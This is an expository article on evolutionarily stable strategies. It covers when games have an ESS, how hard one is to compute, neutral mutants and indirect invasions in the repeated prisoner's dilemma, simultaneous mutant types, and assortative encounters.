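In a game with two actions, if each action is the better reply to itself, as in the stag hunt, both pure strategies are ESSs and the mixed equilibrium is not. If each action is the better reply to the other, as in Hawk–Dove, the mixed equilibrium is the only ESS. If one action is the better reply to both, as in the prisoner's dilemma, that action is the only ESS. The mathematician John Haigh proved, in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 article, that every two-action game has an ESS unless a player's own choice never affects their payoff.

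A game with three actions may have no evolutionarily stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only Nash equilibrium of a single population is to play each action a third of the time. Any mutant earns 0 against these residents, as they do against each other, so the second condition applies. It requires a resident to earn more against a mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. But a resident earns 0 against any mutant, and a mutant earns 0 against its own kind because wins and losses between two players with the same strategy cancel out. The condition therefore fails, and the equal mix is only neutrally stable.

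*The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Etessami and Lochbihler, 2008) varies the payoff for a tie in rock-paper-scissors. If the payoff is negative, the equal mix is an ESS, because a mutant that favours one action ties more often with its own kind than a resident does with it, and each tie lowers its payoff. If a tie is worth more than 1, each pure strategy is a strict equilibrium and so an ESS. For any value from 0 to 1 there is no ESS. In the ordinary game a tie is worth 0, the edge of this range, so a slight penalty for ties would create an ESS. When a tie is worth one half, no sufficiently small change to the payoffs creates one. *Evolutionarily stable strategies of random games, and the vertices of random polygons* (Hart, Rinott and Weiss, 2008) stresses that games without an ESS are not isolated cases, since some still have none after any small enough change.

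Haigh had expected every game to have an ESS, apart from trivial exceptions, until he found a counterexample with three actions. Its best replies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Maynard Smith reported that a simulated population playing a game of this kind cycled without settling. He added that every game he and his colleagues had thought of as a model of a biological process had at least one ESS.

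In 1976 Bishop and Cannings proved that the actions used by one ESS can't all be among the actions used by another. Suppose s is an ESS and m is a different strategy that uses only actions s also uses. All of these actions are best replies to s, so m ties with s against residents. The stability condition then gives u(s, m) > u(m, m), so m is not a best reply to itself. It is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and so not an ESS. The lecture notes *MA3662 Lecture 16* give a slightly more general result, in which m may use any best replies to s, including actions that s leaves out.

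The theorem rules out many strategies without checking each one. In Hawk–Dove, the half-Hawk ESS uses both actions, so neither pure strategy can be an ESS. In the stag hunt, both pure strategies are ESSs, so the mixed equilibrium can't be. An ESS that uses every action in a game is the only ESS, and also the only Nash equilibrium of the single population. No two ESSs use exactly the same set of actions, so a finite game has only finitely many ESSs. A game with three actions has at most three, and rock-paper-scissors has three when a tie is worth more than 1. A game can have many more Nash equilibria than ESSs. If each player's choice affects only the other player's payoff, every strategy is a Nash equilibrium but none is an ESS, because every mutant ties with the residents against every opponent.

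An ESS also can't be weakly dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. If y weakly dominates s, then y earns at least as much as s against s. If it earns more, s is not a Nash equilibrium. If it earns the same, the stability condition requires s to do better than y against y, which weak dominance rules out. S2 is not an ESS because S1 weakly dominates it, earning the same against S2 and more against S1.

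An ESS resists some mistakes as well as mutants. Weibull reports that an ESS is always a "perfect" equilibrium, one that survives when players occasionally choose an action by accident. It is also "proper", meaning it survives when more harmful accidents are much rarer than less harmful ones. The reverse doesn't hold, since the equal mix in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is proper but not an ESS.

Whether a game has an ESS can also depend on how the game is described. Conitzer proves that if two actions always earn the same, no ESS uses either of them, because a mutant could shift some probability from one to the other and earn the same as the residents against every opponent. For instance, suppose Doves in the Hawk–Dove game come in two colours that don't affect any contest. If the model treats the colours as separate actions, the game no longer has an ESS, although the balance between fighting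 and retreating is as stable as before. The modeller therefore has to decide which differences to treat as separate actions.

### Games with random payoffs

Hart and colleagues studied how often large games have an ESS, using games with n actions whose payoffs are independent random draws from the same probability distribution. A pure strategy is an ESS in such a game if it earns more against itself than any other action earns against it. Each of the n actions is equally likely to earn the highest payoff against a given strategy, so each pure strategy has a 1/n chance of being an ESS. The chance that at least one pure strategy is an ESS is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 75% with two actions, 70% with three, and approaches 63% as n grows.

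An ESS that mixes two actions may exist even if no pure one does. The probability that one exists depends on how common extreme payoffs are. If they become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution, as they do in the normal distribution, the probability approaches 100% as the number of actions grows. For distributions with more frequent extremes, such as the lognormal, it approaches only 39%. For these distributions, the probability of having a pure or a two-action ESS approaches 78%. Hart and colleagues conjecture that including larger mixtures raises this to about 84%, which would leave roughly one large game in six without an ESS.

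The difference has a geometric explanation. For any two actions, every action in the game can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against those two. The two actions can form an ESS only if their points are neighbours on the outer edge of the plotted set, where no third action beats them both. When extreme payoffs are rare, the edge gains corners as the number of actions grows, which gives more chances of finding a suitable pair. When extreme payoffs are common, a few outlying points determine the edge. If positive and negative extremes are equally common, the edge almost always has just four corners in a very large game.

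Every one of these games does have a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs in nature are not independent random numbers, so the percentages don't measure what share of real conflicts have an ESS. They do show that games other than rock-paper-scissors can lack one.

### How hard it is to find an ESS

To check that a strategy is an ESS, one may have to consider every mixture of the actions that earn the same payoff against it as it earns against itself. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the game.

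A problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The question "Is this strategy an ESS?" belongs to coNP because a single successful mutant proves that the answer is no. It is also coNP-complete, meaning at least as hard as any other problem in the class. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every problem in coNP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Avramopoulos (2015), in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, shows that the question stays this hard even if both players always receive the same payoff.

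Etessami and Lochbihler show where the difficulty comes from by turning a well-known problem about networks into a game. Each node of a network becomes an action. Two different nodes earn 1 against each other if they are linked and 0 if they are not, and a node earns 0 against itself. The residents play an additional action, a. Every action, including a, earns 1 against a, so all of them tie against the residents. Against any node, a earns (k − 1)/k, where k is a number chosen in advance.

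Suppose the network contains d nodes all linked to each other, and a mutant picks one of these at random each time. Two such mutants earn 1 unless they pick the same node, so they average (d − 1)/d. The residents therefore do better only if d is smaller than k. No other mixture of nodes earns more against itself than one based on the largest group of linked nodes, so a is an ESS exactly when the network has no group of k nodes that are all linked. With k = 3, for example, any triangle in the network supplies a mutant that earns 2/3 against its own kind, the same as a resident earns against it, and the stability condition fails. The game includes two further actions so that only a can be an ESS. A fast method for deciding whether a game has an ESS would therefore also quickly decide whether a network has such a group, which is a famously hard problem.

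With this construction and another, Etessami and Lochbihler proved that deciding whether a game has an ESS is at least as hard as every problem in NP and every problem in coNP. They also showed that the problem belongs to the larger class Σ₂ᵖ, but did not determine its exact difficulty.

Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works whatever comes next. A standard example is deciding, for a logical formula whose variables form two groups, whether the first group can be set so that the formula is true however the second is set. Deciding whether a game has an ESS takes the same form, because an ESS is a strategy that defeats every mutant. Conitzer proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. His first proof uses duplicate actions to keep certain strategies out of any ESS. He admits that this may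 look like "a bit of a cheat", and in an appendix he proves the same result without duplicates.

The problem is easier when no unused action ties exactly with the actions in use. A short calculation with the payoff table can then check the stability condition for all mutants at once. Etessami and Lochbihler call an ESS regular if the residents use every action that is a best reply to their strategy, and deciding whether a game has a regular ESS is only NP-complete. When payoffs are random draws from a continuous distribution, an unused action has zero probability of tying exactly, so every ESS is regular.

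Conitzer finds it ironic that the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a concept often used to model how simple processes reach equilibrium, is harder to compute than Nash equilibrium. This difficulty gives a reason to doubt that populations always find an ESS quickly when one exists. If they did, finding an ESS would only require simulating the population for a while and checking the strategy it reached, which would make the problem much easier than computer scientists believe it is. But these results concern the hardest cases, and Conitzer notes that the games people study may have a structure that makes them easier.

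The usual way to find an ESS is to go through the possible sets of actions and check each one for an ESS that uses exactly those actions. A game with 20 actions has about a million such sets. Ganzfried compared this method with a new algorithm on random games, standard test games and a model of cancer. The usual method was faster because the great majority of the games had an ESS that used only a few actions.

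## Neutral mutants and invasions in two steps

Some mutants tie with the residents however common they become. They earn as much as a resident does against residents, and as much as a resident does against mutants:

u(m, s) = u(s, s) and u(m, m) = u(s, m)

Both brackets of the payoff gap are then zero, so selection neither spreads nor removes the mutant, and its share changes only by chance. Biologists call such a mutant neutral. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant can beat it. When a mutant earns as much as a resident does against residents, a neutrally stable resident must earn at least as much against the mutant as the mutant earns against its own kind, whereas an ESS must earn more. Maynard Smith used the concept in his 1982 book.

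A neutral mutant does not harm the residents by itself, but it changes which strategies everyone meets. Once it is common, another mutant that could not have invaded the original population may do well.

### How a harmless mutant lets in a harmful one

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix ties on average with every mutant, so the share of mutants that always play rock drifts. Suppose it reaches 10% by chance. Mutants that always play paper had no advantage before, but they now earn 0.1 on average while the residents and the rock players still earn 0, so paper spreads.

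Economist Matthijs van Veelen calls this an indirect invasion. In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, van Veelen (2012) points out that neutrally stable strategies can differ greatly in stability, depending on whether their neutral mutants let other mutants invade. A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no chain of mutants, each neutral to the one before, leads to a mutant with an advantage. Every ESS is robust because it has no neutral mutants, and every robust strategy is neutrally stable. The equal mix in rock-paper-scissors is neutrally stable but not robust.

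A robust strategy can still have neutral mutants, as long as their spread doesn't let another mutant invade. In the Hawk–Dove game with Doves of two colours, the proportions of the colours can drift, but a mutant that fights too often or too rarely still does worse than the residents. In 1985, B. Thomas called such a group of strategies an evolutionarily stable set. Its members all earn the same against each other, and each would be an ESS if the others did not exist. In this game, the set contains every strategy that plays Hawk half the time, however it divides the other half between the colours.

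Van Veelen's earlier working paper, *But some neutrally stable strategies are more neutrally stable than others* (2010), proves that a robust strategy and its neutral mutants, direct and indirect, always form a set of this protective kind. Under the replicator equation, the population may drift within the set but returns to it after a small disturbance.

The distinction matters most in games with several moves, which typically have no ESS. A strategy for such a game includes replies to situations that never come up when everybody follows it. A mutant that differs only in one of those replies therefore behaves just like a resident.

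### Retaliators, Mice and Probers

Maynard Smith and Price's simulation of animal fights contains an indirect invasion, although they did not call it one. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of their five strategies. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. If it avoided serious injury, it could gain up to 20 more for saving time and energy. Each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent.

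Mice run away from any attack, and Retaliators hit back. A Prober-Retaliator also hits back and usually fights harmlessly, but on 5% of its harmless turns it tries a dangerous move. It then returns to harmless fighting if the opponent hits back, and keeps attacking if not. Hawks always attack. Bullies attack too, but run away from an opponent that keeps hitting back. The average payoffs against the three milder types were as follows.

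| Row player's payoff | against Mouse | against Retaliator | against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

Retaliator is only neutrally stable, because Mouse ties with it in both of the first two columns. In a population of Retaliators, probing doesn't pay, since a Prober-Retaliator earns 26.9 and a Retaliator 29.0. But if Mice have drifted to a share q, a Prober-Retaliator earns

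26.9(1 − q) + 56.7q = 26.9 + 29.8q,

which is more than 29.0 once q passes 2.1/29.8, or about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price give the same figure. The other two aggressive types need many more victims. Bullies can invade once a quarter of the population are Mice, and Hawks only when nearly half are.

In the table, Mice earn 17.2 against a Prober-Retaliator and Retaliators earn 23.1, so Mice lose ground to Retaliators as Prober-Retaliators spread. Without Mice, a Retaliator does better than a Prober-Retaliator against both of the remaining types, so Retaliators recover unless something keeps supplying Mice. Maynard Smith and Price thought there would be a steady supply, because young, old, sick and injured animals behave like Mice whatever their genes. If there are enough of these animals, they argued, Prober-Retaliators will permanently outnumber Retaliators.

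### Tit-for-tat and its neutral mutant

Most research on neutral mutants concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds and can react to what the other did. The number of rounds has to be uncertain. If both players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it. Nothing they did in the round before could change that, so they would defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average. The payoffs for one round are those used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 3 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator.

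Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, made this game famous with a computer tournament. According to a review by Brembs (1996), *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, 14 submitted strategies and one random one played 200 moves against each other. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, had the highest average score. It won again in a later tournament with 62 contestants. Tit-for-tat wins on its total score over many contests, because it never defects more often than its opponent and so never outscores it in a single contest.

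The table gives the expected totals over a whole game for tit-for-tat and for players who always cooperate or always defect.

| Row player's payoff | against tit-for-tat | against cooperator | against defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Cooperator | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Defector | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 3, from exploiting its partner in the first round, while the tit-for-tat players earn 20. But unconditional cooperators earn exactly what tit-for-tat players earn as long as nobody defects, so their share of the population, q, can drift. A defector then earns 3(1 − q) + 30q = 3 + 27q, so defectors invade once q is more than 17/27, or about 63%.

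Defectors do not necessarily take over. Let t be the share of tit-for-tat players and d that of defectors. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat earns d(18t − 1) more than the population's average. So while defectors are present, tit-for-tat spreads if it makes up more than one eighteenth of the population and declines if it makes up less. Under the replicator equation, a few defectors entering a population of 80% cooperators and 20% tit-for-tat players grow to about 30% of it. They then have too few cooperators left to exploit and die out, leaving about 69% tit-for-tat players and 31% cooperators. Defectors take over permanently only if drift has left tit-for-tat below one eighteenth. A mixture of cooperators and tit-for-tat players that defectors can invade may thus belong to a larger set of mixtures to which the population returns.

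Drift can also carry a population out of defection. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give an example with two variants of tit-for-tat. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Among defectors it always defects, so it is neutral. The other variant cooperates in the first two rounds before it starts copying. With ten rounds on average, it earns 1.9 less than a defector would against defectors, but 17 more against suspicious players, because it draws them into lasting cooperation. It therefore does better than the defectors once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population. Selection then carries the population towards a mix of about 17 of these cooperative players for every suspicious one, in which nearly everyone cooperates.

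In a population of 1,000, the descendants of one neutral mutant have about a 1% chance of reaching 10% of the population by drift, and about a 0.16% chance of reaching 63%.

### No strategy is stable against everything

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that every pure strategy in that game shares tit-for-tat's weakness. Axelrod had concluded that reciprocal cooperation was likely to evolve where individuals meet repeatedly, partly because strategies like tit-for-tat were evolutionarily stable. The 1987 result cast doubt on several of his conclusions.

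Brembs retells their argument with two rare mutants in a population of tit-for-tat players. One is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It never defects first, so it ties with tit-for-tat. The other is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Recurrent mutation keeps it at a low level. When tit-for-tat meets a suspicious player, they take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player earns about 8.9 over an average of ten rounds. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the suspicious player's first defection, so both cooperate from the second round on, and tit-for-two-tats earns 17. If 1% of the population are suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats earns about 0.08 more than tit-for-tat on average, and this advantage makes it spread without drift.

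The same construction works against any pure strategy. When such a strategy plays against itself, it always goes through the same sequence of moves, so its responses to any other sequence are never seen. A twin that differs only in those unseen responses is a neutral mutant. A third strategy can depart from the usual sequence and then respond more favourably to the twin's reply than to the resident's, so that the twin does better than the resident. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that this is always possible if the chance of another round is high enough, which with the payoffs used here means above one third. In 1994 Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that randomise.

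Boyd and Lorberbaum's invasion needs both mutants at the same time. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant first spreads by drift and then gives another mutant an advantage. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that if the repeated game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be invaded this way, including mixtures of finitely many strategies. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria and infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, but no strategy that is robust against indirect invasions, and hence no stable set. An earlier version, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), adds that there are generally paths both towards more cooperation and towards less.

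### From equilibrium to equilibrium in simulations

A path out of an equilibrium might exist but be so hard to find that no real population would take it. García and van Veelen tested this with simulations in which mutation could produce a wide range of strategies. They represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a list of states. Each state specifies whether to cooperate or defect, and which state to go to after each possible move by the opponent. Tit-for-tat needs two states, and always defecting needs one. A mutation adds or deletes a state, changes a state's move or changes where it leads. Any machine can turn into any other in a finite number of mutations.

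Their runs began with a population of defectors. In each generation, members met in random pairs to play the repeated game, and the next generation inherited strategies with probabilities proportional to payoff. The runs they show had 512 or 1,024 individuals, a 0.75 chance of another round, and one mutation per 10,000 individuals per generation. Each single-round payoff was 1 higher than the one used here.

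To tell whether a population was in equilibrium, García and van Veelen had to check whether any of infinitely many rival strategies could do better against the prevailing one. An opponent's best move depends only on the machine's current state, so they could do this without testing each rival. For each state, a program estimates the highest total an opponent could still earn, and updates the estimates until they stop changing. If no opponent can earn more against the machine than the machine earns against itself, the machine is a Nash equilibrium. In large populations, nearly all the prevailing strategies passed this test.

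None of the equilibria lasted, and the populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. To avoid counting every passing mutant as a change, García and van Veelen described the population at each moment by the few strategies that together made up at least 90% of it. They then checked whether each departure from an equilibrium began with neutral mutants and ended with an advantageous one. In populations above 500, more than 80% of the departures were indirect invasions of this kind, and at 1,000, up to 100% were.

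Axelrod's earlier simulations, with 20 individuals over 50 to 150 generations, already included collapses of cooperation. Later researchers who saw cooperation emerge did not always run their programs long enough to see it break down. Kristian Lindgren found similar cycles in 1991 in runs of up to 90,000 generations.

In the 2010 version, García and van Veelen argue that the way indirect invasions work makes populations somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, but that no strategy, however sophisticated, can end the cycles. They therefore expect the amount of cooperation to depend less on how sophisticated the players are than on which mutants tend to appear. García and Traulsen (2012) provide evidence for this in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Most models assume that a mutation is equally likely to produce any strategy. When García and Traulsen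 replaced this with other reasonable assumptions, there was less cooperation.

### When complicated strategies cost more

Even a small penalty for complexity can break an exact tie between two strategies. A strategy that keeps track of its opponent presumably takes more effort than one that always does the same thing. In *In and out of Equilibrium II*, van Veelen and García (2012) subtract a small amount from each strategy's payoff for every state its machine has. Unconditional cooperators then have a direct advantage in a population of tit-for-tat players, because they earn the same from the game and their machine has one state fewer.

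Because of the cost, no equilibrium strategy has states that it doesn't use against itself. An equilibrium strategy that punishes defectors must therefore use its punishing state even when there is nothing to punish. Van Veelen and García prove that every neutrally stable strategy defects in the first round. One example defects once and then cooperates. Whenever the opponent defects against its cooperation, it defects once more before cooperating again. With the payoffs used here and ten rounds on average, two such players earn 18 each before costs, while an unconditional defector earns about 14.2 against one of them.

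This strategy still has a neutral mutant with the same number of states, which defects once at the start and then always cooperates, so it never punishes defection. Defectors earn 27 against this mutant, so they can invade when it exceeds about 30% of the population. None of the cooperative equilibria is robust, and unconditional defection is an ESS with a uniform invasion barrier.

In van Veelen and García's simulations, populations with low complexity costs still visited strategies with quite different levels of cooperation, although that reasoning would suggest that defection wins in the end. A mutant with a tiny complexity cost is almost neutral, so it can spread by chance nearly as easily as if it had no cost. Suspicious tit-for-tat, for example, can still drift into a population of defectors. Defection resists such mutants only while their share of the population stays below the invasion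 barrier, which is lower when the cost is smaller.

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a finite population in which mutation kept reintroducing three strategies, tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. They lowered tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its complexity. Defection is the only strict equilibrium in this model, so it would be the safe prediction in an infinite population. Instead, the finite population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. It could spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat.

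The payoffs used above help explain this. Suppose tit-for-tat costs 0.5 per game. In a population of tit-for-tat players, cooperators earn 20 and the residents earn 19.5, so cooperators spread slowly. Defectors among cooperators earn 30 against 20 and spread fast. Once defectors have taken over, selection works against tit-for-tat until it makes up more than one twelfth of the population. A few mutants would never reach that share in an infinite population, but in a small one they sometimes do by chance.

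García and Traulsen later criticised the use of this model to explain cooperation. Two of its three strategies cooperate, so when selection is weak and mutation largely determines how common each strategy is, mutation itself favours cooperation.

### What mistakes do to ties

Twins in the repeated game tie only because some situations never occur. In real life these situations do occur, because people and animals make mistakes. Two years after his article with Lorberbaum, Boyd took this into account in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs, and a twin that replies differently to one of them does better or worse. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

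Unconditional defection meets this requirement, because cooperating with someone who will always defect is not worthwhile, whatever has happened before, but ordinary tit-for-tat does not. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. The other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. The injured player can expect about 11 from the rest of the game by retaliating, but 20 by continuing to cooperate. Boyd found that tit-for-tat is stable if it is modified so that a player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and goes on cooperating.

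Mistakes thus give unconditional cooperators, which would otherwise be neutral mutants of ordinary tit-for-tat, an advantage over it. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* considers a population of 100 in which players occasionally err. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with a probability of 1.3%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. Cooperators then easily invade the tit-for-tat population because they avoid long runs of retaliation, and defectors soon invade in turn.

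Other strategies cope better with mistakes. Brembs describes one that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund called Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift. It repeats its last move after a good result (2 or 3 in the payoffs used here) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1). If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. A Pavlov player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 3 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot drift in. A defector exploits Pavlov in every second round and earns about 15.8 in a game that lasts ten rounds on average, less than the 20 that each of two Pavlov players earns. In simulations by Nowak and Sigmund in 1993, with random mutants appearing about once every 100 generations, a strategy close to Pavlov ended up dominant in more than 80% of 40 runs.

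Boyd's *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that the earlier impossibility proofs may rest on a technicality, the assumption that players can follow a rule perfectly. That seems right for exact ties. But rare mistakes make only small differences in payoff, so a nearly neutral mutant can still drift, as it can when complexity costs are tiny. An ESS of this kind may have a very low invasion barrier. Lindgren's simulations included players who made mistakes and still produced cycles.

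### How much of the population a strategy needs

Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, defended Axelrod's main idea in a different way. They accepted that part of his evolutionary argument was false, and asked how large a share of the population a strategy needs to resist invaders. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, which makes the equilibrium they support the easiest to reach and keep. Less efficient strategies need a larger share, and pure defection needs the largest. Their theorems also cover the stag hunt and many other games.

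In the table for ten rounds, for example, tit-for-tat earns more than defection once it makes up more than one eighteenth of a population that contains only these two strategies, so defectors have to exceed 17/18 of the population to displace it. With four rounds on average, tit-for-tat needs more than one sixth.

This is compatible with García and van Veelen's proof that some succession of mutants can lead a population out of any equilibrium. Bendor and Swistak measure how much of the population must change before a strategy fails, not whether mutants could bring about that change. A strategy that needs only a small share of the population to remain stable may last a long time and return soon after it has gone.

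How long cooperation lasts in a model also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) argues that researchers have too often chosen them by hand. A player who remembers only the opponent's last move must choose whether to cooperate or defect in the first round, after cooperation and after defection. This gives eight possible strategies, of which the usual model includes three. García and Traulsen compared the two sets in simulations with a population of 20, an average of ten rounds and the payoffs used here with 1 added to each. With the usual three, the population consisted much of the time of tit-for-tat players and cooperators, until drift produced enough cooperators for defectors to invade. With all eight, reciprocity still led to cooperation, but somewhat less of it.

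One strategy that modellers usually leave out cooperates in the first round and then always defects. It gets nothing back from a defector for cooperating, yet in García and Traulsen's simulations it could be about as common as unconditional defection. Tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, the two equilibria of the three-strategy model, clearly dominated only when selection was very strong. García and Traulsen recommend starting with every strategy that a given amount of memory allows, and using a smaller set only after simulations have shown which ones matter.

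## Several kinds of mutant, and mutants that meet each other

The test for an ESS covers one kind of mutant at a time and assumes random meetings. Real populations often contain several rare types at once, and carriers of a rare strategy tend to meet each other because they are related or learned it from the same person. Either condition can allow mutants to invade a population that plays an ESS.

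### Two mutants at once

Hawk–Dove residents who play Hawk in half of their contests resist pure Hawks or pure Doves arriving alone. Suppose both arrive together, so that 2% of the population are pure Hawks, 1% are pure Doves and 97% are residents. A random opponent then plays Hawk with probability 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.505. On average, a Hawk earns 0.485, a resident earns 0.490 and a Dove earns 0.495, so the Doves do better than the residents. If the same Doves had arrived alone, they would have earned 0.505 and the residents 0.510.

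The pure Hawks make the population slightly too aggressive, so Doves do better than residents, who fight half the time. This happens whenever pure Hawks outnumber pure Doves, however rare both are, so no barrier protects the residents against both at once.

Weibull notes in his textbook that an ESS need not withstand several kinds of mutant at once. In *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012) require the residents to earn more than every kind of mutant present, provided each kind is rare enough, and prove that only a pure strategy can meet this standard. If the residents mix several actions, each of those actions can also arrive as a pure mutant. The residents' payoff is a weighted average of what these mutants earn, so at least one mutant does as well as the residents or better. Hawk–Dove therefore has no strategy stable in this sense.

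A strategy that withstands any two kinds of mutant withstands any number of them, because for each kind, all the others together are equivalent to a single opponent that mixes their strategies. The exact condition is that the residents' strategy is an ESS and that any strategy that does equally well against residents does no better than the residents' strategy against any other opponent. A strict equilibrium meets this condition because every other strategy does worse against residents. Its barrier applies to the mutants' combined share of the population.

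In games with two actions, every pure ESS is stable against several kinds of mutant at once. Ghatak and colleagues believed that this doesn't always hold with three or more actions, but they had no counterexample. The following game is a counterexample.

| Row player's payoff | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is an ESS. A mutant that ever plays C earns less against residents than they earn against each other, and one that mixes only A and B earns less against its own kind than A does against it. But if 1% of the population play B and 2% play C, A players earn 0.98 and B players earn 0.99. B keeps this advantage only while C players outnumber B players, and C players die out quickly unless mutation or immigration replaces them. Similarly, tit-for-two-tats needs a steady supply of suspicious players to invade tit-for-tat.

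### The average returns to the equilibrium

The Doves' success against half-Hawk residents does little damage, because the residents still earn more than the mutants as a group. Several kinds of mutant together earn, on average, exactly what a single kind would earn by mixing their strategies in the same proportions. An ESS earns more than any such mixture when the mutants' total share of the population is below its uniform barrier. In the example, the residents earn 0.490 and the mutants average 0.488.

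The pure Doves grow faster than the residents only while there are more pure Hawks than pure Doves, and during that time the pure Hawks' share shrinks. If each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff, the pure Hawks fall from 2% to about 1.4% and the pure Doves rise from 1% to about 1.4%. The residents end with 97.2%, up slightly from 97% when the mutants arrived. The population then plays Hawk exactly half the time, and all three types earn 0.5.

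Cressman and Apaloo state the general result, which Cressman's 1992 book calls strong stability. Individuals may carry any collection of mixed strategies, as long as some combination of them averages to s. The population's average play then returns to s after a small disturbance if and only if s is an ESS. The shares of the types that produce this average need not return to their earlier values, so some mutants may never disappear, but an animal entering a contest faces the same risks as before.

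The average doesn't always return, even when the residents resist each pure mutant. In the three-action game from Ganzfried, A resists B alone and C alone, but not a mutant that plays B and C half the time each, because B and C earn 4 against each other.

The same invasion works with separate pure types. If 1% of the population play B and 1% play C, the residents earn 1.98 and both mutants earn 2.00. Both mutants earn more than the residents as long as each is less than three times as common as the other. They take over, and the population ends up half B and half C. Everyone then earns 2, and an A player would earn 1.

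The two mutants don't need to arrive together. B alone dies out only slowly, because the residents' advantage over it shrinks as B becomes rarer. If a few C players appear in the meantime, they spread, because they earn 4 against each B player while a resident earns 1. Once C is more than a third as common as B, B stops declining and spreads too. This is a reason to include mixed mutants in the ESS definition even for a species whose members never randomise, since a mixed mutant represents a group of pure ones.

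### Assortment

If encounters are random, mutants meet each other only in proportion to their share of the population, which is close to zero at the start of an invasion. Relatives, neighbours and people who share a religion or a school meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bergstrom measures this tendency with an index for a population of inborn cooperators and defectors. The index, r, is the chance that a mutant meets a mutant minus the chance that a resident meets a mutant.

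The number of residents who meet mutants must equal the number of mutants who meet residents, so a mutant's chance of meeting a mutant is linked to a resident's chance of meeting one. If mutants make up a share e of the population, a mutant meets another mutant with probability r + (1 − r)e, and a resident meets a mutant with probability (1 − r)e. This is equivalent to each individual meeting its own type with probability r and otherwise meeting someone at random. Meeting is random when r is 0, and each type meets only itself when r is 1. A mutant meets another mutant with probability at least r, however rare mutants are.

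For example, suppose each child copies the strategy of one parent, chosen at random, and plays against a full sibling. If a child copied a rare mutant, the other parent is almost certainly a resident. The chance that the sibling copied the same parent is one half, so r is one half.

Now let a share e of cooperators enter a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. A cooperator expects 3[r + (1 − r)e] − 1 and a defector expects 3(1 − r)e. The cooperator's advantage is

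3r − 1,

whatever the value of e. Cooperators therefore invade when r is greater than one third, and go on to take over the whole population. Under random meeting, defection is a strict equilibrium that resists any number of cooperators, but among siblings a single family of cooperators can displace it. For a benefit b and a cost c, the condition is rb > c, which is the rule for helping relatives that the British biologist William Hamilton published in 1964.

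In general, rare mutants earn (1 − r)u(m, s) + r·u(m, m), while residents earn u(s, s). To resist them, a strategy has to satisfy

u(s, s) ≥ (1 − r)u(m, s) + r·u(m, m) for every m.

If the two sides are equal for some mutant m, then u(s, m) + u(m, s) must be greater than u(s, s) + u(m, m). When r is 0, these requirements reduce to the two ESS conditions. When r is positive, what mutants earn from each other matters while they are still rare, even if they do worse than residents against residents.

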